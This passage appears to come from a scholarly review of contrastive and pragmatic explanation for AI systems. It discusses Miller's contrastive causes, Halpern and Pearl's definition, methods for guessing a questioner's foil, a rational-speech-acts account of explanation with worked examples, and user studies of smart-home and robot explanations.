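| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Anything that does not match a row exactly gets the label "unknown".

If an animal gets the label "bee", changing any of its five features would remove the label, so all five are causes. But if someone asks why it is a bee rather than a fly, only its stinger and its four wings matter, because a fly has no stinger and only two wings. CC4 removes the other three features, which bees and flies share. Even someone who knew only the number of wings could give a satisfactory answer, although they could not list the causes of the label.

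Suppose the animal is a spider with only seven legs, so the program labels it "unknown". A user knows that it has eight eyes and no stinger, but nothing else. Under the 2005 definition, "it has seven legs" is an explanation by itself, because no row of the table has seven legs. If the user expected the label "spider", Miller's answer is that the animal has seven legs rather than eight, which also tells the user what would have produced that label.

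Miller works out the answers for "bee rather than fly" and "unknown rather than spider". We can get the others by comparing the rows:

| Label | Foil | What differs | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | Fly | Stinger, wings | 2 |
| Bee | Beetle | Stinger, number of eyes, wings | 3 |
| Bee | Spider | Everything | 5 |
| Unknown (seven legs) | Spider | Legs | 1 |
| Unknown (seven legs) | Beetle or fly | Everything except the stinger | 4 |
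| Unknown (seven legs) | Bee | Everything | 5 |

A foil shortens the answer only when it closely resembles the actual case. For the seven-legged spider, most foils make the answer longer than the plain explanation, which mentions only the legs.

The last two rows depend on the 2005 definition of cause. Miller uses Halpern's 2015 modification, though he notes that other definitions can replace it. Under the modification, the seven legs are the only cause of the label "unknown", because changing the other features never produces a match while the animal has seven legs. The answer to "why unknown rather than bee?" is then just "seven legs rather than six". But a six-legged animal with eight eyes and no wings would still be unknown. This contradicts Miller's first theorem, that making all the changes listed in the contrastive causes would bring about the foil. In the proof, Miller does not check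 whether the additional changes it needs satisfy CC1.

Another of Miller's examples needs correcting. A second program compares the label with one that a person has given the image, and passes the image if the labels agree or if either is unknown. The image of the seven-legged spider has no human label, so it passes. To explain why it passed rather than failed, Miller contrasts it with an eight-legged animal that a person has labelled "spider". But those labels would agree, so that image would pass too. For it to fail, the person would have to have labelled it wrongly, for example as "beetle".

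### Does K already contain the foil?

Miller remarks that Halpern and Pearl's definition is already contrastive in a sense, because it selects causes by what the explainee does not know. K partly serves as a foil. In one of Miller's examples, a planning program takes a preparatory step, and a user asks why it did not take the main action instead. A user who knows the goal and the program's rules can infer that the main action was not yet possible, so there is nothing to explain. But if the user doesn't know that the action has a precondition, the explanation is that it has one and that the precondition was not met.

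However, the foil has to be a separate input, because K cannot supply it. The 2005 definition requires the explanandum to be true throughout K, so the foil is false throughout K. Suppose two users have the same K for the seven-legged animal, but one expected "spider" and the other "bee". Halpern and Pearl's definition gives them the same answer, although one needs to hear about a single feature and the other about five.

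K and the foil can also conflict. Suppose Alice asks why the office television is muted today but was not muted yesterday, when it was also playing. Bob's rule was in force on both days, so CC4, the difference condition, removes it and leaves only the meeting. But Alice has never heard of the rule, and without it the meeting does not explain the silence to her, so no true answer satisfies all the conditions.

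CE4 is a problem for a different reason. Suppose a user can see everything about the seven-legged animal except its legs. The user can infer from the label "unknown" that it does not have eight. No intervention would make the user unsure about this, because setting the number of legs fixes it everywhere in K, and setting any other feature leaves the legs unchanged. "Seven legs rather than eight" therefore fails the second half of CE4. The same problem arises when Miller compares this animal with a normal spider. He admits that the user already knows the normal one has eight legs, but includes this in the answer anyway. It would be simpler to require only that X = x be new to the user.

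### Guessing what the asker had in mind

Miller's definitions take the foil as given. In his survey of research on how people explain things, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he warns that people often ask only "why X?" and that getting them to state a foil may be difficult or even infeasible.

One might guess the foil from what the asker considered most likely beforehand. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested whether people do this. They gave 200 participants 15 short stories in which, for example, Sally opens a window, and divided them into four groups. One group chose what someone who asks "why did Sally open the window?" has in mind: rather than doing something else, say, or rather than someone else doing it. The other groups answered different questions about the same stories:

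| Question | Correlation with the chosen foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

The best predictor was therefore what people who knew the outcome thought could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that the outcome changes which alternatives come to mind. They also tested four language models. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, matched it in 10. Besch and Gerstenberg recommend stating the foil when asking a chatbot why something happened.

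A program can also avoid choosing a single foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) considers agents that act on beliefs, goals and preferences. One such agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Explaining why it did not fetch a colleague's card instead takes only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated examples, full explanations became longer as the agents became more complicated, but the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full one had more than ten parts.

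If the user does not state a foil, Winikoff includes every part that would be relevant to at least one possible foil. This is safe, but the explanation may not be any shorter. In the coffee example, going to the shop is also a possible foil, and it makes all six parts relevant.

*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) considers programs that weigh arguments against each other. It uses the arguments that attack the one in question as the foil, so here too everyone who asks gets the same foil.

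### An orange status light

Herbold and colleagues try to guess the foil for a particular user. Their plugin for SmartEx assumes that the user expected a different rule to fire, so it looks for the most likely rule. If an error occurred, it picks the last rule that fired for that device. Otherwise, it scores the candidate rules on up to four factors:

- **Similar preconditions.** The number of conditions that the candidate shares with the rule that fired, divided by the number of distinct conditions in the two rules together. Suppose a fan starts if the room is above 25°C and someone is there, and the air conditioning also requires a summer month. The score is then 2/3. If no rule fired, the program leaves this factor out.
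- **Ownership.** 1 if the user created the rule, and 0 otherwise.
- **Frequency.** How often the rule has fired in a certain period.
- **Earlier explanations.** How often the system has explained the rule to this user.

SmartEx uses ownership to guess what a user knows, and the plugin uses it to guess what the user expects.

A standard ranking method called TOPSIS combines the factors, giving each equal weight. It rescales them and constructs two imaginary rules, one with the best score on every factor and one with the worst. A candidate's final score is its distance from the worst rule divided by the sum of its distances from both rules, so the best possible score is 1.

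Herbold and colleagues tested the plugin on a status light outside a meeting room. Alice has set rules that turn it green when the room is empty, orange when it is occupied, and off in the evening. Bob has set a rule that turns it blue if rain is expected at lunchtime. In the first test, most people have left a meeting but a few are still in the room. Alice sees the others in the hallway and wonders why the light is still orange. The candidates score as follows:

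| Expected light | Similar preconditions | Ownership | Frequency | Earlier explanations | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (room empty) | 0.333 | 1 | 65 | 3 | 0.830 |
| Off (evening) | 0 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Blue (rain) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.356 |

The program correctly guesses that Alice expected green. It then fills in a template, and a language model corrects the grammar. These are the results of all four tests, with the reasons slightly shortened:

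| Explainee | What happened | Guessed foil | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, after a meeting | The light is orange | Green | The room is occupied |
| Bob, who has noticed the rain | The light is orange | Blue | The room is occupied |
| Bob, late for a meeting | The light is off after a faulty installation | Orange | There was an installation error |
| Alice, in the morning | The light is off and no rule has fired | Green | There was motion in the room or the door was not closed |

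All four guesses match what the person in the story expected. But Herbold and colleagues wrote the stories themselves and made up the numbers for frequency and earlier explanations, so the tests show only that the program can produce such answers.

They do not give the scores for Bob's question about the rain. If we keep Alice's numbers and change only who owns the rules, green scores 0.55 and blue 0.50, so the program would wrongly guess that Bob expected green. It would guess blue if, for example, it had never explained the green light to Bob. Bob expects a blue light because it is raining, but none of the four factors takes the rain into account. A program that checked what could have happened instead, as people seem to do, could favour rules whose conditions are currently met.

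### When the guess is wrong

The effect of a wrong guess depends on the template. When another action happened, the program takes its reason from the rule that fired, so the foil changes only the words after "instead of". If Bob heard that the light was orange instead of green, the reason would still be true, and he could tell that the system had guessed wrong.

But this also means the answer is not contrastive in Miller's sense. Alice and Bob ask about different foils but get the same reason. If the conditions for both the orange and the blue light were met, Bob needs to know why the meeting took precedence over the rain, which the answer leaves out.

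A wrong guess matters more when nothing happened, because the program takes its reason from the guessed rule. If it had guessed in the morning that Alice expected a blue light, it would have told her that no rain was expected, and she would not have learned about the door. Even with the correct guess, the program gives her possible reasons joined by "or", because the template negates the rule's whole precondition. The program could have found the actual cause, that the door was not fully closed, by checking each condition separately.

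An explanation that uses the wrong foil can also leave out the information a person wants. In one of Winikoff's tests, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because tossing it had not occurred to them.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, measured the value of a good guess more directly. In their experiment, 628 people chose exercises for fictional characters, most of them with advice from a program. The program explained its advice in different ways, and participants then made further choices without help. These are their average scores, adjusted for how well they did beforehand:

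| Explanation during practice | Correct choices afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the choice that most people would probably make | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Reasons for the program's choice only | 39% |
| No advice | 32% |

The predicted foil was clearly better than no foil, but its advantage over a random one was only marginally significant. It did at least as well as the foil participants chose themselves, even though the program used the same prediction for everyone. This is encouraging for systems that have to guess the foil, but the experiment measured how well people learned a task, not whether they got the answer they wanted.

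A wrong guess matters more if the program also gives advice. Trapp and colleagues found that users preferred counterfactual explanations mainly when they wanted to solve a problem. The researchers also tell the user how to bring about the guessed event, so if the guess is wrong, the user learns how to get something they did not want.

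## A thatched roof and the listener's decision

People who ask why often have a use for the answer, and a foil does not reveal what that use is. Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought and a neighbour called Bob (not the Bob with the television) asks why. Bob knows the roof was thatched and that it had not rained recently, but not whether either causes fires. His own roof is also thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it.

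This example comes from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard and the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, all at Stanford University. They keep Halpern and Pearl's K and use of actual causes. They add a speaker, Alice, who chooses what to say, and a decision that Bob has to make. An explanation is good to the extent that it helps him decide well. Harding and colleagues argue that we no longer need separate conditions requiring explanations to be new or minimal, because speakers who try to be useful will usually give such explanations anyway.

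### From "because" to a decision

Let Thatch, Drought and Fire each be 1 if the statement is true of the house. Bob knows that all three are 1, so he is unsure only about the equation for Fire. He considers four models equally likely:

- Thatch alone: Fire = Thatch
- Drought alone: Fire = Drought
- Both together: Fire = min(Thatch, Drought)
- Either one: Fire = max(Thatch, Drought)

Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him in every model. Keeping it saves money if thatch is harmless and is a mistake if it is not:

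| | Thatch alone | Drought alone | Both together | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Harding and colleagues build their account on the "rational speech acts" framework, which linguists and psychologists use to model conversation. In the formulas below, ∝ means "is proportional to", m is Alice's message, and (M, u) is a pair of model and setting:

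1. **A literal listener updates his beliefs.** He takes "because the roof was thatched" to mean that Thatch = 1 is an actual cause of the fire. He discards every pair in K where this is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.
2. **He acts on those beliefs.** He chooses action a with probability π(a | m) ∝ exp(β_L × the expected reward of a). The number β_L measures how reliably he picks the best option. At 0 he chooses at random, and as β_L grows he almost always chooses the best.
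3. **The speaker chooses a message.** Alice knows the true pair (M, u). For each message, she works out the reward U(m) that the literal listener can then expect. She chooses m with probability P_S(m | M, u) ∝ exp(β_S × (U(m) − Cost(m))), where the cost covers the effort of saying and understanding the message.
4. **A pragmatic listener asks himself why she chose it.** He updates by P_L(M, u | m) ∝ Prior(M, u) × P_S(m | M, u), where Prior is his probability before she spoke, and then acts as in step 2.

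The goodness of a message is the reward that the pragmatic listener can expect after hearing it, minus what he could have expected without it:

Goodness(m, M, u) = Σₐ π_L(a | m) R(a, M, u) − Σₐ π_Prior(a) R(a, M, u)

Here R is the reward from the table. A negative result means that Alice should have said nothing. Halpern and Pearl had used "goodness" for the chance that an answer, if true, is a cause.

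Step 1 works with most definitions of an actual cause, provided that each of two sufficient causes counts as a cause by itself. The 2005 definition meets this requirement, but Halpern's 2015 modification does not.

### What the answer is worth to Bob

Suppose that thatch and drought caused the fire together. Alice can cite either one. Both messages are true, and each rules out one wrong model, so they give Bob the same amount of information about which model is right. They are not equally useful. If we set β_L to 1, the literal listener responds as follows:

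| What Bob hears | Model ruled out | Expected value of keeping the roof | Chance that he replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | −0.5 | 62% |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | Drought alone | −1 | 73% |
| "Because there was a drought" | Thatch alone | −0.33 | 58% |

Bob should replace his roof, so Alice cites the thatch. She would also cite the thatch in every other model where it is a cause, and would cite the drought only if it were the sole cause.

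Suppose Alice always picks the more useful message and both take the same effort to say. If a pragmatic Bob hears only about the drought, he concludes that the thatch played no part and keeps his roof with probability 73%. Citing the thatch has a goodness of about 0.11, and citing the drought about −0.35. Mentioning only the drought is worse than saying nothing, even though the drought did help cause the fire.

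These gains depend on Bob sometimes choosing the worse option. Before Alice speaks, keeping the roof has an expected value of −0.5, so if Bob always picked the best option, he would replace the roof whatever she said, and both messages would have a goodness of 0. Harding and colleagues say that they mostly assume perfect choosers, but their printed pay-offs do not give the intended result for such a chooser. The result would hold if, for example, a new roof were so expensive that keeping a harmless roof was worth 4. Bob would then keep the roof by default and replace it on hearing about the thatch, for a gain of 1.

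Alice's explanation does more than tell Bob what to do. Suppose she thinks he is as likely to want his house to burn down, so that he can claim the insurance, as to want to keep it safe. He would act in opposite ways depending on which he wants, but in either case he needs to know whether thatch causes fires, so citing the thatch is still best.

The decision adds something that K cannot represent. Another neighbour might have the same K as Bob but be deciding whether to move to an area without droughts, and so need to hear about the drought. Halpern and Pearl's definition has to treat the two neighbours alike because they have the same K.

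Harding and colleagues apply the same idea to an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician cites multiple haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the corner. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that what makes a cause relevant changes with the context. Harding and colleagues interpret all four people as describing parts of one causal model, each choosing the part that matters to their listeners. If a court asked a physician who had seen the crash whether the driver was distracted, an answer about internal injuries would be useless, even though the witness is a physician.

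### When nobody knows what the listener wants

Most people who ask why do not say what they are trying to decide. For these cases, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to influence things like the explanandum, and they represent this with a "manipulation game". Bob names one variable other than Fire, and his score is the total probability of the settings in which changing that variable would change whether there is a fire.

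Suppose that one roof in ten is thatched and that there is a drought 60% of the time, independently of the roofs. The scores are then:

| Variable Bob names | Thatch alone | Drought alone | Both together | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatch | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Drought | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If fires need both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, which gives 0.6. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, which gives 0.4.

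A listener who hears that one of the two variables was a cause will name that one, because its average score over the remaining models is 2/3, against 1/3 for the other. Alice should therefore cite the thatch, the rarer cause, if the fire needed both, and the drought, the more common cause, if either was enough. Without her help, Bob would have no reason to prefer either variable, so her answer raises his expected score by 0.25 in both cases. If a pragmatic Bob knows that thatch is rare and hears Alice cite it, he can also infer that the fire is more likely to have needed both causes than to have needed only one.

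### Does an explanation have to be a cause throughout K?

Harding and colleagues accept EX1 but reject EX2, EX3 and EX4. EX2 requires an explanation to be a cause everywhere in K where it is true. "The roof was thatched" is true in all four of Bob's models, but it is not a cause in the one where drought alone causes the fire. It therefore fails EX2 even if thatch was the only actual cause, in which case it seems to be the only good answer.

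In their own account, the word "because" solves this problem. Bob learns that the thatch was a cause, so he discards the model in which it was not. This also helps with Victoria's tan, which Harding and colleagues adapt into a story about a trip to Rome. "She went to the Canary Islands" failed EX2 because she might have had cloudy weather there and used a salon. But a friend who hears that she is tanned because she went to the islands can rule that out and infer that it was sunny, so adding "and it was sunny" would tell the friend nothing more. This explains better than the 2005 probability scores why people are satisfied with the trip alone.

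The roof example is a weaker objection to Halpern and Pearl than it looks. Under their general definition, Alice can add a statement ψ that thatched roofs can cause fires. This rules out the model in which drought acts alone, so the answer satisfies EX2 but fails EX4, like the answer for Mr Johansson's friend. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's poster, *Toward a formal pragmatics of explanation*, treats EX2 as the requirement that explanations cite actual causes, and presents counterexamples only to EX1, EX3 and EX4.

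### Telling people what they already know

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard use the roof as an objection to EX4 in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, the conference version of the paper. If thatch caused the fire, "it had a thatched roof" seems the best answer, although Bob already knows it. They consider that Halpern and Pearl could reply that the real explanation is what Bob learns from this answer, that thatch causes fires. They object that the definition would then describe what someone learns from an explanation, and that it would be unclear why this should have to be minimal.

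The reply works for the roof example. The new causal information belongs in ψ, and Bob's answer passes if EX4 applies to the whole pair, as it had to for Mr Johansson's friend. Minimality would still keep unnecessary claims out of ψ. Harding and colleagues' own formula also supports the reply, because a message that doesn't change Bob's beliefs doesn't change his choices either, so its goodness is 0. A helpful explanation must therefore tell the listener something new, even if the events it mentions are familiar.

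The question in another of their examples is harder to answer. Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before and does not know whether that matters. He wants to apologise for the right things. Charlie has left the room for a moment, and Alice has time to mention only one cause.

Suppose Charlie is cross only about the lateness. "Because you were late" is true in both of Bob's models, so a literal listener learns nothing from it. A pragmatic Bob realises that Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he apologises only for being late. If the right apology is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and he would otherwise have tossed a coin, the goodness of Alice's answer is 1.

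Halpern and Pearl's definition still fails here even if EX4 is applied to the whole pair. The lateness is a cause in both models, so EX3 removes any ψ about birthdays as unnecessary, and Bob already knows what remains. He learns from Alice's choice of words, but the definition does not include a speaker. Harding and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, since Alice could normally mention both causes. They add that every real explanation omits most causes, so listeners often have to interpret what a speaker did not mention.

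### Billiard balls and forbidden offices

Harding and colleagues cite *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) as evidence that people often explain things by mentioning what the listener already knows. The paper reports two online experiments. Some participants watched two billiard balls roll towards a third, ball E. Each ball first had to get past a blocker, and one ball got through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. For some participants, both balls had to get through to send E through a gate, while for others one was enough. Other participants watched two employees set off a motion detector in an office, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. In this scenario, one of the events was forbidden rather than unlikely.

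In the first experiment, 154 participants (after exclusions) first chose which of the two events better explained the outcome. They then saw a new case in which both events had again happened, but were not told which was unlikely or forbidden. They learned only that a man called Ben had explained the outcome by citing one of them, and they had to infer which situation he had seen. The second experiment, with 143 participants, reversed the task. People knew which event was unlikely or forbidden and had to infer whether the outcome had needed both.

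| | Outcome needed both events | One event was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: chose the unlikely or forbidden event | 89% | 32% |
| Experiment 2: chose the unlikely or forbidden event | 87% | 33% |
| Experiment 1: confidence that Ben's event was the unlikely or forbidden one (0 to 100) | 85 | 41 |

In the second experiment, participants' confidence that the outcome had needed both events averaged 74 out of 100 when Ben cited the unlikely or forbidden event, and 27 when he cited the other. Kirfel and colleagues calculate that someone who knew how often people make each choice and used Bayes' rule would give 72.5 and 27.5.

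Participants already knew that both events had happened, but they still learned something from Ben's explanation, either about how likely or permissible the event he cited was or about how the outcome depended on it. This is good evidence that a familiar fact can carry new causal information. But nobody in these experiments had to explain anything to a person who already knew the facts, so the results do not show how often speakers cite familiar facts for this purpose. *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024) gives similar evidence about listeners. Its participants tried to infer the rule behind draws from urns, and they came closer when they heard which event someone had picked out as the cause than when they only saw the draws.

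The manipulation game predicts the direction of these choices but not their strength. In the game, citing the rarer cause when the outcome needs both always has the same advantage as citing the more common cause when one is enough (both advantages are 0.5 in the table of roof scores). Participants, however, chose the unlikely or forbidden event 89% of the time when both were needed, and the other event only 68% of the time when one was enough. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that unexpected events are also worth mentioning because the listener may not know about them. This would strengthen the preference for the rarer cause when both are needed and weaken the preference for the more common cause when one is enough.

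*Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that people almost never tell listeners what the listeners already know. In the experiment, Alice is walking Bob to a shop when he asks why they are going this way. One hundred participants chose what she should say from four statements, about a street closure, her need for cash, a closed shop and a strike at the bank. A model that penalized redundant statements fitted their choices well, with an r² of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect fit). Without the penalty, r² fell to 0.51.

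These findings are compatible with the roof example. The Bob on the walk already understands how a closed street affects a route, so hearing again that it was closed would teach him nothing, but the Bob with the thatched roof does not know what thatch does.

Harding and colleagues can also explain why new information is usually better. Suppose that fires need both thatch and drought, and that Bob is equally likely to be deciding about his roof or about moving away. If he does not yet know that either is a cause, citing the thatch and citing the drought are equally useful. Once he knows that droughts cause fires, citing the drought helps with neither decision, but citing the thatch still helps with the roof. Machino, Shprints and colleagues (2024), in *Listener Knowledge Structures Commonsense Explanation*, tested a related model in which the speaker tries to bring the listener's beliefs closer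 to her own. The model predicted well which of several causes people thought best to cite when they knew what the listener had already heard.

### Two roommates and a carton of milk

Bob comes home to find some of his milk gone. He knows that Charlie, Dana or both of them drank it, and that either could have done so alone. Alice knows that they both did. The case has the same structure as the either-match fire, so "both of them" fails EX3. But Bob wants to confront whoever took the milk, and "both of them" seems the right answer for that purpose.

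Harding and colleagues give him a reward of 1 for confronting exactly the right people, −1 for confronting only the innocent roommate, and 0 otherwise. If Alice mentions only Charlie, a literal listener cannot decide between confronting Charlie and confronting both, so he has an even chance of choosing correctly. If she mentions both, he is certain to choose correctly. She will therefore give the longer answer unless its penalty is at least 0.5 greater than that of the shorter one.

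Halpern and Pearl could reply that each roommate is an explanation and that Alice can give both. This is true, but their definition treats either one as complete, so it does not show why Bob would want to hear the other.

In the roof example, the longer answer has no such advantage. Bob would learn exactly which model is right from "because of the thatch and the drought", but he needs to know only that thatch is a cause. If the extra words take any effort, Alice will leave out the drought. So the account implies a preference for short answers only when the extra detail would not help the listener.

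However, the formula for goodness does not include this preference. Cost affects which message Alice chooses, but goodness measures only what Bob gains, so the short and long answers about the roof score the same. Anyone who thinks unnecessary detail makes an explanation worse would have to subtract the cost in that formula too.

People also add detail to prevent later questions. In one of Chandra and colleagues' scenarios, Alice needs cash and the bank workers are on strike. These two facts are enough to explain her current direction, but participants also wanted her to tell Bob that Main Street was closed, because he would otherwise be puzzled on the way back. EX3 would exclude this statement because it is irrelevant to the question he asked.

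How easy an explanation is to understand can also depend on its wording. If a short circuit caused a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year, "the short circuit" and "the most noteworthy event of the year" refer to the same event. Most people find the first description easier to understand, but someone who has heard about the event and does not know what "short circuit" means would find the second easier. Halpern and Pearl's definition cannot distinguish the two descriptions because it deals with events, not the words for them.

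### A pigeon and a scarlet target

The same reasoning can determine how general an explanation should be. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it is red" seems a better explanation than "because it is scarlet", although both are true.

Harding and colleagues suppose that Bob wants to buy targets for a demonstration. He knows that the pigeon pecks at scarlet, but not whether it also pecks at crimson, blue or both. This gives four possible models, and he gets a reward of 1 only if he buys exactly the right colours. "Because it is scarlet" is true in all four models (the paper's list omits one, apparently by mistake), so a literal listener has to guess and is right a quarter of the time. "Because it is red" is true in two models, one in which the pigeon pecks at both shades of red and one in which it pecks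 at every colour, so a literal listener who hears it is right half the time.

A pragmatic listener does better. He reasons that Alice would have said "because it is coloured" if the pigeon pecked at every colour, so when she says "red", he buys scarlet and crimson. This raises his expected reward from 0.25 to 1. If she said "scarlet", he would conclude that the pigeon pecks at nothing else, and his expected reward would fall to 0.

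Bob can see that the target is scarlet, and therefore red. If Halpern and Pearl's EX4 applies only to events, it rejects both answers because he already knows both facts. Halpern and Pearl could put the pigeon's training in ψ, but a modeller would still have to supply a variable for "red". According to Harding and colleagues, the right level of detail depends on what Bob has to buy. If the shop sold only scarlet and blue targets, the difference between scarlet and red would no longer matter to him.

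### A speaker who knows everything and wants only to help

In all these examples, Alice knows the true model and setting, what Bob considers possible, and what he has to decide, or at least how likely each decision is. She also wants only to help him, and he knows this. Harding and colleagues say later work could relax the assumptions of full knowledge and perfect cooperation.

Relaxing them would change the results. If Alice sold tiled roofs, she would have a reason to blame the thatch whatever the cause, and a Bob who trusted her would learn the wrong lesson. The short answer Dana got about the muted television also falls outside the account, because it served the owner's wish for privacy rather than her needs. SmartEx already had to guess what each user knew, and a program in Alice's place would also have to guess their decisions and pay-offs.

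Harding and colleagues also assume that all the models in K have the same variables. They point out that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener has never thought of, and they leave that case for later work.

The formula for the speaker has a gap too, since it weighs a message's usefulness against its cost but does not require Alice to tell the truth. Suppose a patient takes a drug that usually works, but recovers before it can act. "She recovered because of the drug" is false, but it could teach a listener how to cure the next patient, which is what the manipulation game rewards. The formula could therefore favour this answer over a true one. Kirfel and colleagues use a similar case to warn against judging explanations only by their future usefulness. The simplest remedy is to let Alice choose only from true messages.

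*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* supports its model with earlier findings, such as those about likely and unlikely causes, which its authors already knew when they built the model. It reports no new experiment. The closest thing to a direct test is *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024), which tests a related model that assumes speakers choose explanations that are both true and useful. The researchers varied the listener's goals and available actions across twelve conditions, and the model accurately predicted that people prefer explanations that point to the best intervention.

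This supports the account of how speakers choose explanations, but how good an explanation is depends on what listeners gain from it. Measuring that would mean giving people different explanations and comparing the decisions they make afterwards. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), which studies route directions, argues for this kind of test because a fluent explanation can still be causally wrong or focus on details that don't help anyone find the way.

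## Robots and smart homes tested with users

Researchers have tested some contextual factors on users, but they have not tested SmartEx's table of who should get which view. Most of their experiments measure whether people like an explanation or find it useful. These measures do not show whether people understand the system better or act better afterwards. Understanding and acting well also differ, since someone may follow an instruction correctly without knowing why it works.

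### A locked door and a silent speaker

Trapp and colleagues tested their counterfactual explanations in 15-minute interviews with 17 people, whom they recruited through personal contacts. Each participant saw illustrations of six puzzling scenes in a smart home or office. For each scene, they ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation at all. These are four of the six pairs, slightly reworded:

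| Scene | Causal explanation | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Door | It is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m. | It would be open if it were after 8:30 a.m. |
| Lights | They are at 70% because only one person is in the room | They would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector |
| Speaker | It is still off because no rule ran | It would be on if there were no meeting |
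| Air conditioning | It is on because it is sunny and all the windows are closed | It would be off if the door had been open for over ten minutes and a window were open |

Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations did better overall. The causal ones came first slightly more often, but they also came last more often. At the end, participants rated the language of the causal explanations 4.24 out of 5 and that of the counterfactual ones 2.94. They rated the content of the counterfactual explanations slightly higher, at 3.65 against 3.53, but with 17 participants that difference is too small to mean much.

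Participants favoured causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change what the system was doing. People who had said beforehand that they liked short explanations or solutions also tended to choose counterfactual ones. Trapp and colleagues report no significance tests for these patterns. The device and the wording also varied from scene to scene along with time pressure, so the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate.

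The two explanations in a pair often differ in more than form. For the lights, one mentions the people in the room and the other mentions the projector, so participants may simply have preferred one fact to the other. For the speaker, the causal explanation gives almost no information, and only the counterfactual explanation identifies a cause. If the speaker would be on without the meeting, then the meeting is a cause of the silence and could serve as a causal explanation under Halpern and Pearl's definition.

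The finding that people prefer counterfactuals they can act on is also uncertain. Trapp and colleagues say that the counterfactual suggests a useful change in the door scene, and that nothing can be changed in the air-conditioning scene. The printed explanations suggest the reverse, because the door explanation depends on it being later than 8:30, which nobody can control, while the air-conditioning explanation depends on opening a window, which anyone can do. If Trapp and colleagues used the same labels in their analysis, they may have counted the wrong scenes as ones people could act on.

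### A robot that goes to the dishwasher first

Someone asks a household robot to put the dirty cups from a table into the dishwasher. Although the table is nearer, the robot goes to the dishwasher first, because the dishwasher door is closed and the robot cannot open it while holding cups. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 students, researchers and academic staff about six kitchen scenes in which a robot did something unexpected. Participants read at least three scenes. For each scene, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six possible explanations were.

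Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Wang and colleagues say this made people over three times as likely to want one, but that confuses odds with probabilities. If their regression used the ratings unchanged, it predicts that 42% of people who are not at all surprised want an explanation, 71% of those one point higher, and 99% of those who are extremely surprised. This supports Gärdenfors's view that people ask why when something surprises them, though many also want an explanation of things they expected.

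| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the decision | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| Only the overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the surprising action | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues call the key facts "contextual factors", but in a structural model, facts such as the closed door, which caused the robot's action, would be ordinary events. The survey did not vary who was asking, so it did not test whether different people need different answers.

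This result fits two of Halpern and Pearl's conditions. EX4 requires an explanation to be new to the person who asks, and the person who gave the order already knows the goal and has just watched the action. EX3 would remove the redundant action, which lowered the rating by 0.32. Wang and colleagues compare these averages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance.

They then wrote two algorithms for robots that have beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has conditions under which the robot may adopt it, and a large plan can contain smaller ones. The robot proceeds as follows:

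1. For each action, it keeps a list of the actions that the user would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, it prepares an explanation and adds the action to the list.
2. It collects the conditions of the larger plans that contain its current plan.
3. It looks ahead for the first action that will change one of these conditions. This gives the intention behind the surprising action.
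4. It returns the conditions together with the actions up to that point.

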